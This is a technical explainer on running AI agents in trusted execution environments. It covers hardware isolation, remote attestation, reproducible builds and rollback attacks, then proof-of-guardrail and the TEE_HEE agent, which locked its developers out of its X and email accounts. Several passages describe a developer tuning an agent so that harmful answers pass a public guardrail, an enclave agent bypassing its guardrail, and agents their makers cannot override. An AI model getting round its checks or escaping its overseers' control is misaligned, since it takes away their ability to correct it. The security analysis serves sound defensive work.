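# Trusted execution environments for AI agents: what they guarantee, and what changes when the agent calls an outside model

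## What a trusted execution environment is, and what it means to run an agent in one

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. A program inside can work on secret data, and at least in principle the machine's owner cannot read the data or alter the program. On servers, TEEs are mainly used in cloud computing, where customers run software on someone else's machines. The industry calls this use of TEEs confidential computing. Developers have since begun to run AI agents in TEEs. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, calling outside services along the way.

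TEEs address the problem that whoever controls a machine (the host) controls what runs on it. Encrypting disks and network traffic doesn't protect data while it is being processed, because a processor needs data in readable form to compute on it, and on an ordinary server the host can copy that data from memory. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes a cloud provider's access to the memory of its customers' virtual machines as unrestricted.

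A dishonest host has more ways to abuse an agent than a database. The host can read the conversation, rewrite the model's standing instructions, or swap the model for a cheaper one. Agents also hold passwords and access keys, which the host can take and use to post messages or send money in the agent's name. The user sees only the agent's output and may not notice any of this. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that prompt filters and tool sandboxes are software, so a host with enough privilege can bypass them.

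### Isolation and memory encryption

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the usual industry definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE). Unauthorized parties cannot view data in use inside a TEE, and they cannot add to, remove or alter its data or code. "Unauthorized" covers the operating system, administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access. The definition requires only "a level of assurance" of these protections, and the consortium's stated goal is to make an attack by the machine's owner not worth the cost.

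A trusted execution environment protects data mainly through access control and encryption. Inside the processor, data is readable, and the processor's access rules keep other software away from it. Main memory sits on separate chips, where those rules are not enough, so the processor encrypts whatever it sends there. According to ANSSI, the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, the program computes on it, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back. The key stays in hardware, where even the most privileged software cannot access it. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Intel's TDX, one of the systems described below, the processor can also detect tampering when it loads data back.

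Someone who cannot decrypt memory may still be able to alter it by recording an encrypted block and putting it back later, so that the program reads an old value. Published accounts conflict on whether the hardware detects this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists replay among the kinds of tampering that a TDX machine detects, whereas Cheng and colleagues write that TDX has no defence against physical attacks that roll memory back. Cheng and colleagues studied the design more closely, and the two statements are compatible if the benchmark paper refers only to attacks by the host's software. The consortium lists rollback and replay as grey areas that vendors treat differently. This matters for an agent that pays bills, because a rollback might erase the record that it has already paid one.

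The host also loads the program. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes how untrusted system software copies the initial code and data into the protected memory of Intel's SGX, so the host knows all of it. ANSSI makes the same point about confidential computing generally. An agent's access keys therefore cannot safely ship with its code. A remote party has to send them after launch, once the TEE has proved to that party which program it contains, a procedure called remote attestation.

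Even when a trusted execution environment works as intended, the host can still stop the program at any time. The host also carries the program's network traffic, so the program has to encrypt that traffic itself. Cheng and colleagues also list the program's sources of randomness and time among the inputs that an adversary can manipulate, so a program that has to decide whether a bill is overdue could be given the wrong date.

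Sources disagree about how well TEEs protect against a determined host. The consortium says confidential computing should address basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the memory bus, and excludes only sophisticated attacks that need long or invasive access to the chip. ANSSI says hardware vendors treat all physical attacks as out of scope. The agency concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and tells users worried about this to find a provider they trust or run their own hardware. It still advises customers to turn confidential computing on, because doing so makes many attacks harder.

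### What each type of hardware protects

Every TEE requires the user to trust its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. ANSSI splits this base into a manufacturer's part (the processor, its memory encryption engine and the firmware that the vendor signs) and a user's part (the code running inside the TEE). On an ordinary cloud server, the base also includes the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones). A TEE removes those from the base, and how much remains depends on where the TEE's boundary is drawn.

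Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) draw the protected boundary most tightly, around part of a single process. The protected part, called an enclave, needs to contain only the private data and the code that works on it. In Costan and Devadas's example, a service that processes medical images puts the code that decrypts and analyses an image inside the enclave and leaves the code that receives and stores the encrypted uploads outside. Intel lists the software in an enclave's trusted computing base as a trusted runtime system, the developer's code and third-party trusted libraries. The enclave also relies on the processor itself. Such a small base is easier to review, but somebody has to split the application in two. Some frameworks put a whole application into an enclave instead, but ANSSI remarks that they lose the benefit of a small base. For agents, Forough and colleagues see SGX as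 a place for especially sensitive parts, such as credential handling, because limited enclave memory and the overhead of entering and leaving the enclave make it cumbersome for a whole agent.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, which then goes by the name of confidential virtual machine. Existing software runs in it without changes to its source code, so it suits agents far better. The price is a larger base. For TDX, Cheng and colleagues count the following:

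- the processor and the Intel technologies built into it, SGX among them;
- software that Intel signs, above all the TDX Module, which manages the protected virtual machines in the hypervisor's place;
- everything the customer runs inside, from the guest operating system upwards.

Intel publishes the source code of the TDX Module, but customers still have to trust that the signed version matches what they reviewed.

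AMD reached a similar design in three generations. SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory, SEV-ES also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers, and SEV-SNP added a table that tracks who owns each page of memory, to protect against a hypervisor that corrupts, replays or remaps it. A small security processor on the same chip manages the encryption keys. The trusted computing base includes this processor, AMD's firmware and everything that runs in the virtual machine. In either vendor's design, a flaw in the library that opens PDF files may therefore expose the agent's bank credentials, unless the developer has isolated the library from the credentials inside the virtual machine. SEV-SNP offers four privilege levels within the virtual machine that can help with this.

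ANSSI reports that cloud providers typically supply the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine and the virtual security chip used to verify later stages of startup, often without letting customers review either. Customers therefore have to trust some of the host's code, even though the design was supposed to remove the need to trust the host.

AWS Nitro Enclaves also isolate a virtual machine, but they use Amazon's own hypervisor to do it. The hypervisor takes processor cores and memory from a customer's rented server and blocks the customer's other software and administrators from accessing them. This makes the hypervisor part of the trusted computing base, and Amazon is both host and vendor. An enclave can protect data from the developer's own staff, but a user who distrusts Amazon has no separate manufacturer to trust instead.

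None of these processor features covers a graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which large models normally run. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its H100 generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that the GPU must be attached to a confidential virtual machine, and that the two encrypt the data they exchange over a connection the host could tap. The trusted computing base therefore includes the virtual machine's entire trusted computing base, plus the GPU and its firmware, and an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also breaks the GPU's protection. Much of NVIDIA's part is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together how it works from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between components.

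According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also doesn't encrypt its own memory or protect the direct links between GPUs, while the later B100 encrypts both. The H100's memory sits in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it.

### The parts of an agent

Forough and colleagues define an agent as a system, driven by a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention between steps. The agent runs in a short loop. The orchestration code, an ordinary program, sends the model a transcript containing the standing instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a structured request to do something such as search the web or query a database. The orchestration code carries out the call, appends the result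 to the transcript and sends the longer transcript back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call.

All of the model's actions, such as browsing the web or accessing a bank account, go through the orchestration code, so that code is the natural thing to protect. But the code alone doesn't determine what the agent does, because its next action also depends on the transcript. Forough and colleagues see this as the main difference from conventional cloud services, whose logic is fixed in code and separate from the data. A TEE can stop the host from editing the transcript in memory, but it can't stop the agent from fetching a web page that contains hostile instructions (a prompt injection) and reading them as ordinary input.

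One example is an agent that pays a firm's bills from a confidential virtual machine on a rented cloud server. It opens the firm's confidential invoices, asks a model at another company which of them are due, checks the suppliers on the web, and pays them through the bank's API, the interface that lets other programs send the bank instructions. The agent's parts usually run in the following places.

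| Part | In the invoice agent | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | The loop, the standing instructions, any limit on payments | Inside the TEE |
| Model | Reads the invoices and picks out those that are due | Outside, on the model provider's servers |
| Memory | The transcript and the list of invoices already paid | Working copy inside; long-term storage outside |
| Credentials | Keys for the invoice store, the model and the bank | Inside, delivered after launch |
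| Tools | Web search, the bank's payment service | Code that makes the call inside; the service outside |

Designs differ most in where the model runs. Forough and colleagues sketch a design that encloses the model along with local memory, credentials and the checks on tool use, and leaves external storage and services outside. This design requires a confidential GPU and a model whose weights the operator can obtain. Many commercial models are available only through their providers' APIs, so an agent that uses one relies on a model outside its own TEE. When an agent is said to "run in a TEE", often only its orchestration code, working memory and keys are inside. The host of the invoice agent cannot read the invoices, within the limits above, but the model provider can, because the agent sends them to the provider.

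### The parties

Costan and Devadas describe four parties in the basic arrangement: the data owner, the software provider, the machine owner and the hardware manufacturer. The data owner trusts the manufacturer to avoid having to trust the machine owner. An agent that uses an outside model and outside tools adds more parties.

- The user is the firm, which wants its invoices to stay private and its money to go to real suppliers.
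- The developer writes the orchestration code and the standing instructions, and normally decides when to change them.
- The host is the cloud company that runs the server, and the main adversary a TEE should resist.
- The chip vendor (Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA where there is a GPU) makes the hardware and vouches for the keys behind attestation. Nobody who relies on a TEE can avoid trusting it.
- The model provider runs the model and receives the text of the invoices.
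- The tool operators are the bank, the search service and whoever runs the websites that the agent reads.

One company may fill several of these roles, which changes the guarantee. A cloud company that also sells the model receives through the API the data that the TEE keeps from it as host. A developer who rents the server may have administrator's rights over it, which puts the developer in the same position as the host from the firm's point of view. But the developer also wrote the code inside the TEE, which protects whatever code it contains. If that code sends copies of the invoices to the developer, the hardware will not prevent it. ANSSI describes a more common overlap, in which customers of a cloud company use its database or key management service alongside their confidential virtual machines. Once those services handle the data, the customers must again trust the company's whole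 environment.

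## How remote attestation works, step by step

Customers who want a TEE because they don't trust the cloud company have no reason to trust its claim that their program runs in one. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell gives this as the reason for remote attestation. The hardware identifies the program and signs the result, and the customer checks the signature remotely.

### From loaded code to signed document

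*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a program f that takes an input x, which the person checking the result also knows, and a secret s, which that person never sees.

1. The host loads f into the TEE, and the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the loaded code. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and in practice nobody can find two different programs that share one. This hash is the measurement, m.
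2. The program computes its output, r = f(x, s).
3. The program computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r), and asks the hardware to include it in the report data, a field that the program fills itself.
4. The hardware signs m and d together, with a key that neither the program nor the host can read. The signed statement is the attestation document.
5. The verifier, the party that decides whether to rely on the document, receives it along with x and r. It checks that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware with up-to-date firmware. It then compares m with the measurement it expects, and d with its own calculation of Hash(x, r).

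The signature prevents the host from forging or altering the attestation document. Comparing m reveals whether the program was swapped, and comparing d reveals whether the input or output was changed in transit. The check on d depends on the check on m, because the hardware signs whatever the program puts in the report data. d is meaningful only if the verifier can confirm from the code that the program fills that field correctly.

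Jin and colleagues tested these checks by tampering with each part. They changed a line of the program in 10 trials, a random byte of the document in 100 and the output in another 100, and verification failed every time. The trials show that their software makes the comparisons correctly. They did not attack the hardware, and an attacker who extracts a signing key can forge a document that passes. Creating a document took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5.

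The formula r = f(x, s) leaves out the replies that an agent receives from an outside model or a website while it runs, and neither m nor d covers them unless the program adds them to the hash. The program must also add x to the hash. Jin and colleagues built a chatbot that hashes only its response. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the document proves that the bot answered "No", but not what the question was.

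The measurement also describes the program as it was at launch, so software that arrives later needs its own measurement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a chain in which each stage of startup measures the next before starting it. The firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the application. In practice the chain may stop early. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Feng et al., 2026) reports that cloud customers often receive evidence about the platform and the launch but little about the code running inside the virtual machine. If the invoice agent's developer supplies the standing instructions or the payment limit after launch, and nothing measures them,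 a matching m does not verify either one.

### The invoice agent's document, field by field

Suppose the invoice agent runs in an AWS Nitro enclave, where Amazon's hypervisor creates and signs the attestation document. The firm sends the request "list the invoices due this week" (x). The agent uses its access keys (s) to open the invoices, writes a payment list (r), and requests an attestation document to send with the list. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* specifies the document's fields, and AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains the measurements, which are stored in numbered platform configuration registers (PCRs).

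| Field | Content for the invoice agent | What the firm does with it |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | Identifier of the hypervisor module that issued the document | Can log it |
| timestamp | Time of creation, in milliseconds | Rejects an old document |
| digest | SHA384, the hash function used for the registers | Uses the same function on its own build |
| PCR0 | Hash of the whole enclave image | Compares it with its own build |
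| PCR1, PCR2 | Hashes of the operating system kernel and startup code, and of the application | Compares them to see which part differs |
| PCR3, PCR4 | Hashes of the rented server's access role and of its ID | Can insist on one role or one server |
| PCR8 | Hash of the certificate with which the developer signed the image | Can confirm who released the image |
| certificate, cabundle | Certificate for the signing key, and the certificates linking it to Amazon's root certificate | Follows the links to a copy of the root certificate that it already holds |
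| public_key | A public key that the agent generated inside the enclave | Encrypts secrets with it |
| user_data | Hash(x, r), covering the request and the payment list | Recomputes the hash |
| nonce | A random number that the firm sent with its request | Checks that the number is the same |

The user_data field, Amazon's name for report data, holds at most 1,024 bytes, so a long payment list has to go in as a hash. The firm also needs the list itself, so the agent sends it separately.

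A verifier needs to check the registers as well as the signature. If an operator starts an enclave in debug mode, the hypervisor still signs its documents but fills the registers with zeros, which a verifier that checks only the signature would miss. AWS also instructs verifiers to turn off revocation lists, which name certificates that their issuer has withdrawn, so a verifier following this procedure accepts a withdrawn certificate until it expires.

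None of the fields gives the version of Amazon's firmware or hypervisor, and the firm has to rely on Amazon to keep both up to date. A document from Intel's TDX does cover the firmware. Nous Research, an AI developer that helped build an agent on TDX, names four main fields: a hash of the virtual machine's image and launch settings, the report data, the hardware configuration (which shows whether the firmware is a version known to be secure), and a chain of signatures leading to Intel. TDX has five measurement registers, and software can update four of them while the machine runs.

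A verifier also has to know what each register covers on a given platform. For example, Amazon offers a similar service, NitroTPM, for ordinary rented servers. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCR0 and PCR1 always hold constant values there, so that Amazon can update the early startup code. A match on those two registers therefore doesn't show which early startup code ran.

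### Why the document must be fresh

Because a signature remains valid after the facts have changed, the host could save last week's payment list with its document and send both in reply to this week's request. The firm's request has the same wording every week, so m and d would both match.

The usual remedy is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier sends with its request and the hardware signs along with everything else. A document containing the nonce must have been produced after the verifier chose that number. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is a signed timestamp, which works if the clock is trustworthy, but many TEEs depend on an outside clock that the host may control. In a Nitro enclave's document, the time comes from the hypervisor, which the user has to trust anyway. The other is a separate service that sends all parties a new identifier at regular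 intervals, so each verifier doesn't have to track its own nonces.

A nonce proves only that the hardware signed the document after the verifier chose the number. The measurement in the document may date from a launch months earlier, and an attacker may have exploited a flaw in the running program since then. The nonce is also proof only to the party that chose it, so an auditor who reads the firm's files a year later needs the timestamp to tell when the agent produced a list.

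Some firms will leave the checking to a specialist service, but someone must still compare the nonces. Birkholz and colleagues call the service the verifier and the firm the relying party. The IETF draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) allows two methods. The firm can create the nonce and pass it to the service, or the service can copy the nonce from the document into its result for the firm to compare.

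### From the hash back to the source code

The firm can compare m only if it knows which value to expect. If the developer supplies that value, a match confirms that the developer's program is running, but the firm still has only the developer's word for what the program does. To check that, someone has to read the source code and compile it. The result must match the deployed program bit for bit, because a single different bit gives a different hash. A build process that always gives the same result from the same source is called reproducible.

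Few TEE projects have a reproducible build. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 projects from a public list of SGX software and from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. Only 27 had published both their source code and a measurement or finished program to check a rebuild against. The researchers tried to rebuild all 27. They reproduced seven measurements from public instructions and three more with the developers' help, which leaves 91% of the sample unreproducible.

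The causes were mostly mundane. Compilers may write the time or the name of the build folder into a program. CCF, a Microsoft framework, matched only after its developers disclosed the folder they had used. Gramine is a tool for running ordinary software in SGX. Its instructions named one version of Linux, but the developers had built the release on another. SGX versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB generate a new certificate during every build, so no two builds can match. Wilde and colleagues never learned why 11 of the projects failed, but none of the obstacles they found was inherently hard to remove. Of the 12 SGX developers they interviewed, 10 said they did not prioritise or even consider reproducibility.

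These figures may be too pessimistic for agents. About a quarter of the projects were academic prototypes, and none of those was reproducible. The sample also contained 95 SGX projects but only 15 on AMD's SEV-SNP and three on TDX, which provide confidential virtual machines and suit agents better than SGX does. Four of the 15 SEV-SNP projects were reproducible. Build tools that fix the exact version of every component seem to help. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system.

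Most users will never read source code or compile it. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people do this and publish the measurements they have confirmed. Everyone else would then rely on those people.

Another approach is to run the build itself in a TEE. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that records the source version, the components, the tools and the hash of the finished program, and puts a hash of this record in the report data. This makes verification much easier, because a verifier checks one signature and compares a few hashes instead of rebuilding the program. The builder's own image still has to be reproducible so that outsiders can check what it does. With this method, a hardware flaw that lets an attacker forge the builder's attestation documents would also break the link between source and program.

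This approach can also work when the source code is secret. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the builder certifies that source code with hash h_S produced a program with measurement m_B, and publishes only hashes. But the hashes don't show whether the program copies invoices to its developer, so someone the firm trusts, or another attested program, still has to examine the source code.

### The encrypted channel and the release of secrets

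A fresh document with the right measurement does not by itself protect the messages that follow, because the host carries them. The host could forward the agent's genuine document, then give the firm its own encryption key and read everything the firm sends.

The public key in the document prevents this. The agent generates a key pair inside the TEE, keeps the private key there, and has the hardware sign the public key together with the measurement. The host cannot substitute another key without invalidating the signature. The firm encrypts its messages with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt them. The firm also has to confirm from the source code that the agent never discloses the private key. Birkholz and colleagues note that developers can build attestation into TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, by placing the document inside the certificate a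 server presents when a connection opens.

The agent can now receive the bank credentials that could not safely ship with its code. Amazon's key management service automates this for Nitro enclaves. The firm encrypts the credentials under a key that the service holds and writes the expected PCR0 into that key's access policy. After launch, the agent sends the service the encrypted credentials and an attestation document. According to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, the service rejects the request if the document is missing or invalid, or if its PCR0 differs from the value in the policy. Otherwise, the service decrypts the credentials and re-encrypts them with the public key from the document, so only the enclave can read the reply.

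The policy needs as much care as the code. AWS warns that a new key's default policy gives full access to the account that owns the key, so the account's administrators can let people decrypt the credentials without an enclave. Anyone with permission to edit the policy can also add the measurement of a different program. A firm that would rather not use Amazon's service can run its own key server and check the documents there, using the validation instructions AWS wrote for this purpose, but the documents still come from Amazon's hypervisor.

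### Software updates

Any change to the agent's code, even an urgent security fix, changes its measurement. If the policy accepts only the old measurement, the new version won't receive its credentials, so someone has to decide which versions to approve.

The firm can approve each hash itself, which lets it inspect every version but delays fixes until it does. Or it can write PCR8 into its policy and accept any image the developer has signed. AWS recommends using PCR8 with PCR3 so that the policy keeps working when the image or the server changes. SGX and TDX documents can similarly identify the signer. But relying on the signature lets whoever holds the signing key decide which versions the policy accepts. If the developer releases a version that copies every invoice to the developer's server, the key service will send that version the bank credentials too.

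The host chooses which image to load, so it can also load an old release with a known flaw. The signature on that release remains valid even after the developer has fixed the flaw. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) lists reloading an older, vulnerable program among the dangers of replaying old state. A policy therefore has to exclude versions with known flaws as well as check for a valid signature.

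Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs AI models for Apple's devices, uses a public log to show which software versions Apple has chosen. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of an AI service whose new version starts logging sensitive user data in a way researchers can't detect. In the announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, Apple promises to publish the software image of every production build and record the releases in an append-only log. Users' devices will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders list the releases, check that the log is consistent and download the files.

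The company cannot give one user a special version without leaving a record in the log that others can find if they look. The log cannot prevent a bad release, because the company can list one, and a finished image is harder to inspect than source code. A key server for the invoice agent could apply the same rule and release the bank credentials only to versions in a public log.

### What the host can still do

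The host can still stop the program after a successful attestation. Nous Research writes that its team can still unplug the machine running its agent. The invoice agent's host could also delay the agent's messages until a bill is overdue, or discard the payment list. Attestation gives the firm no evidence about a message that never arrives, and the firm may be unable to tell interference from an ordinary network failure. If the agent numbers its messages, the firm can notice a gap once a later message gets through.

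Restoring old stored data is harder to notice. An agent that must survive a restart has to write to a disk, and the host can restore an old copy of the disk even where the hardware prevents it from doing the same to memory. Check values stored on the same disk don't expose this, because the host can restore both together. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that a running program can detect the change by keeping check values in memory. An attacker can avoid detection by first crashing the machine, which wipes the memory, then restoring the old disk and restarting the program, which can't distinguish this from an ordinary crash.

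Their example is a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN and stores the count on disk. An attacker who repeatedly crashes the machine and restores the disk to its state before the last guess can make unlimited guesses. The same attack on the invoice agent's list of paid invoices would make the agent pay bills twice.

A common defence uses a counter in trusted hardware that can only go up. Each time the program saves its data, it raises the counter and signs the new value together with a hash of the data. After a restart, it can detect an old copy because the copy's signed value is lower than the counter. But if the program crashes after raising the counter and before saving the data, it cannot tell the crash from an attack. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes this problem and notes that such a counter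 normally belongs to one server, so moving the program to another machine requires help from a trusted party.

Detection also doesn't restore the program's latest data. The program can refuse to continue, which protects the firm's money but lets the host shut the agent down. Chu and colleagues instead copy disk writes to other machines so the program can recover lost data. This reduced speed by at most 19% in most of their tests, but throughput fell by 71% in one test that forced data to disk very often.

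Even this fails if the program saves its data too late. If the agent pays a bill and only then records the payment, the host can crash it between the two steps, without restoring any old data, and the restarted agent may pay again. A simpler safeguard is to have the bank refuse a second payment with the same invoice number, because the agent's host cannot roll back the bank's records.

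## What an attested agent can prove: that a check ran, and that it alone holds its keys

Developers have used attestation to support claims that a safety check ran before an agent answered and that only the agent can use its accounts. Users would otherwise have to take both claims on trust. Jin and colleagues built proof-of-guardrail, a system to prove that a check ran. In October 2024, a team from Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, launched TEE_HEE, an agent with sole control of its X account.

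### A public filter around a private agent

A guardrail is a filter on an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Some apply fixed rules, and others use a model to predict whether a text is safe. People who talk to a bot on a platform such as Telegram can't see whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail. Publishing the whole agent would let them check, but developers often treat their prompts as trade secrets. Jin and colleagues therefore keep the agent private and make only the guardrail public.

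Their AWS Nitro enclave starts with a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. Amazon's hypervisor measures this program at launch, and the developer then supplies the private agent as a secret input. The developer can rewrite the agent's prompts without changing the measurement, and users learn nothing about the prompts from the attestation document.

For their tests, Jin and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and sends messages for its owner, with GPT-5.1 as its model. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw can reach a model only through a small relay server, which applies the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. The researchers turned off streaming, which shows users an answer while the model is still writing it, so the guardrail can check the complete answer before anyone reads it.

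Users can ask the bot for proof in the chat. The agent sends its intended answer to another server in the enclave, which obtains an attestation document covering that text. The relay then attaches the document to the reply, so the language model cannot garble it by writing it out. But the model writes the answer twice, once for the attestation and once for the chat, and the two versions can differ. In the conversation about the crypto token, described earlier, the answer in the chat continues "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". Jin and colleagues may have edited the example for print, but a user who relies on the proof should still hash the answer that arrived.

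The tampering trials described earlier cover a developer who removes the guardrail or alters its results, but not an agent that attacks the wrapper from inside. The hypervisor never measures the private agent, so an agent that can run arbitrary commands in the enclave may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts and other text that cannot run as code. A verifier has to confirm from the source code that the wrapper enforces this restriction.

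The enclave made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25 to 38% slower, which the researchers attribute to encryption and network relays. In one test, the average answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, but individual times varied so widely that the percentages are rough. Creating the attestation document adds about a tenth of a second.

The price difference was larger. The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), while a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw cost $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month). Most of the difference comes from memory, because a Nitro enclave has to hold its operating system and all its software in memory. The extra cost would be smaller for a developer who already needs a large server.

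### What a valid proof is worth

A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but guardrails make mistakes. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that labels messages safe or unsafe, on conversations between users and chatbots from the ToxicChat dataset. They also tested Loki, a program that extracts the factual claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence, on a set of factual questions and answers. The table converts their accuracy figures into counts.

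| | Llama Guard 3 (unsafe messages) | Loki (false answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Of 100 bad items, how many pass | 46 | 19 |
| Of 100 good items, how many it flags | 11 | 39 |
| Of 100 items that pass, how many are bad | 13 | 26 |

Llama Guard caught 54 of every 100 unsafe messages (a recall of 0.54). The other 46 passed, and each can carry a valid proof. Safe messages passed about twice as often as unsafe ones (89% against 46%), so a pass only about halves the odds that a message is unsafe. The figures imply that a little over a fifth of the test messages were unsafe. Among the messages that passed, 13% were unsafe.

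These rates would change with other content or a better filter, and GPT-5.1 may refuse a harmful request that the filter missed. But they come from messages that nobody had written to get past this guardrail. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can run a private copy and adjust the agent's instructions until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that presents valid proofs while misleading its users. Verification succeeds because the developer never changes the measured code.

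The filter model in these tests, Llama Guard, also ran outside the enclave. Jin and colleagues called it through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to model providers. The proof therefore shows that the measured wrapper sent each message to OpenRouter and acted on the verdict it received, but not which model produced that verdict. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine server, but the researchers leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the company that runs it.

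Proof-of-guardrail rules out the simplest fraud, in which a developer advertises a filter and never runs it. For stronger assurance, Jin and colleagues advise verifiers to insist on guardrails that researchers have benchmarked and attacked in public. They expect casual users to follow the community's judgement, since few will evaluate a guardrail themselves.

### How TEE_HEE took over its accounts

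TEE_HEE's makers wanted to prove that no person was posting as the agent. Their main example of the problem was Truth Terminal, an AI account on X that had received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal as managing its X account and wallet by itself, but Nous Research writes that a person had to copy its answers and post them by hand. Outsiders could not check who was posting, because anyone who knows an account's password can post as the agent. Developers who promise not to use the password cannot prove that they kept the promise.

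TEE_HEE ran in an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine and changed the passwords itself. Nous Research describes the following steps.

1. The developers give the enclave the address and password of an account at the email provider Cock.li. The enclave opens a browser, checks that the account has no recovery options, and replaces the password with one that it generates.
2. The enclave logs in to X, sets another new password, and links the X account to the email address that it now controls.
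3. It deletes any linked phone number, disconnects other apps and ends all open sessions.
4. It obtains an access token, which lets the agent read and post through X's programming interface instead of the browser.

The email account comes first because anyone who can read its mail can reset the X password. The developers could also have regained access through phone numbers, apps or open sessions. Once the enclave had closed off that access, the agent posted every 30 minutes.

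The wallet was much easier to take over. A private key alone controls money on Ethereum, a public blockchain, so the enclave generated a key and never sent it out. There was no earlier password to replace and no company that could reset the key. Nous Research notes that an agent could sign every post with such a key, so readers could ignore unsigned posts without needing to know who held the X password.

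Right after changing the X account's password, the enclave requested an attestation document with the account's name in the report data. The published code requests this document only after taking over the account, so a document with that code's measurement and the account's name was evidence that the takeover had succeeded.

The enclave locked the developers out of the accounts, but X could still suspend the X account or give someone else access to it, and the email provider could do the same with the mailbox. To address this, Nous Research suggests that platforms run part of their login systems in attested enclaves. TEE_HEE got the text of its posts from a model it reached through OpenRouter. The team says it simply trusted OpenRouter, so the attestation could not rule out that a person was writing the text.

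The agent's exclusive control of the account was also limited to seven days after launch. The program would then print the account credentials to its debug log, so that an administrator could recover the account or give it to another agent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) therefore claims only that no developer could act as the agent "during the run". Followers had no assurance that a post from the second week came from the agent, even though the signature on the original document remained valid.

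### Checking TEE_HEE from outside

TEE_HEE ran on Dstack, hosting software from the company Phala. According to Phala's guide for outsiders, a verifier has to establish that the hardware is genuine, that the virtual machine started from a known system image without a back door, and that it then loaded only the published program.

The evidence is in the four TDX registers that software can update. According to Phala, three of them cover the operating system's kernel and its initial files. The fourth contains a running hash. For each new entry, the software computes

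new value = SHA384(old value ‖ entry)

where ‖ means that it joins the two pieces of data end to end. The final value depends on every entry and on their order, so nobody can remove or rearrange an entry without changing it. TEE_HEE's register had three entries: a hash of the file system, a hash of the configuration file that named the agent's program, and a hash of a certificate. Phala recomputed the register from these three and got the value in the attestation document.

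In the document that Phala's guide decodes, two of the three registers for the operating system contain only zeros, the value that Phala's own script uses for a register with no entries. Phala doesn't explain this, so a careful verifier would have to find out whether another register covered the kernel.

The configuration file contained the agent's API keys, so the team could not publish it for outsiders to hash. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about secret data without revealing the data. The proof showed that the hidden file had the measured hash and named the right program. It revealed nothing about the rest of the file, which could include startup arguments and other settings. Outsiders had to trust the team that nothing there changed what the agent did or who could reach it.

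Outsiders also could not yet fully reproduce the system image from its source code, as Phala acknowledged, but anyone could download the finished image, inspect it and compare measurements. Nous Research's statement that anybody could reproduce the measurement from the public code therefore seems too strong for the version it launched.

Phala also overstated what attestation could prove. About half an hour after the team announced the agent, someone created a crypto token called $TEE, whose nominal value reached $45 million. Phala writes that the token had nothing to do with the agent or its developers, and that the attestation data makes this easy to verify. An outsider can read the measured program and confirm that it does not issue tokens, but attestation doesn't show what the developers did on their own computers.

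### Agents that their makers cannot override

TEE_HEE's makers gave up control of it for a week as an experiment. Some developers want to give up control permanently, and they disagree about whether that is safe. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. The sample is small, and most of the people in it build or sell the technology.

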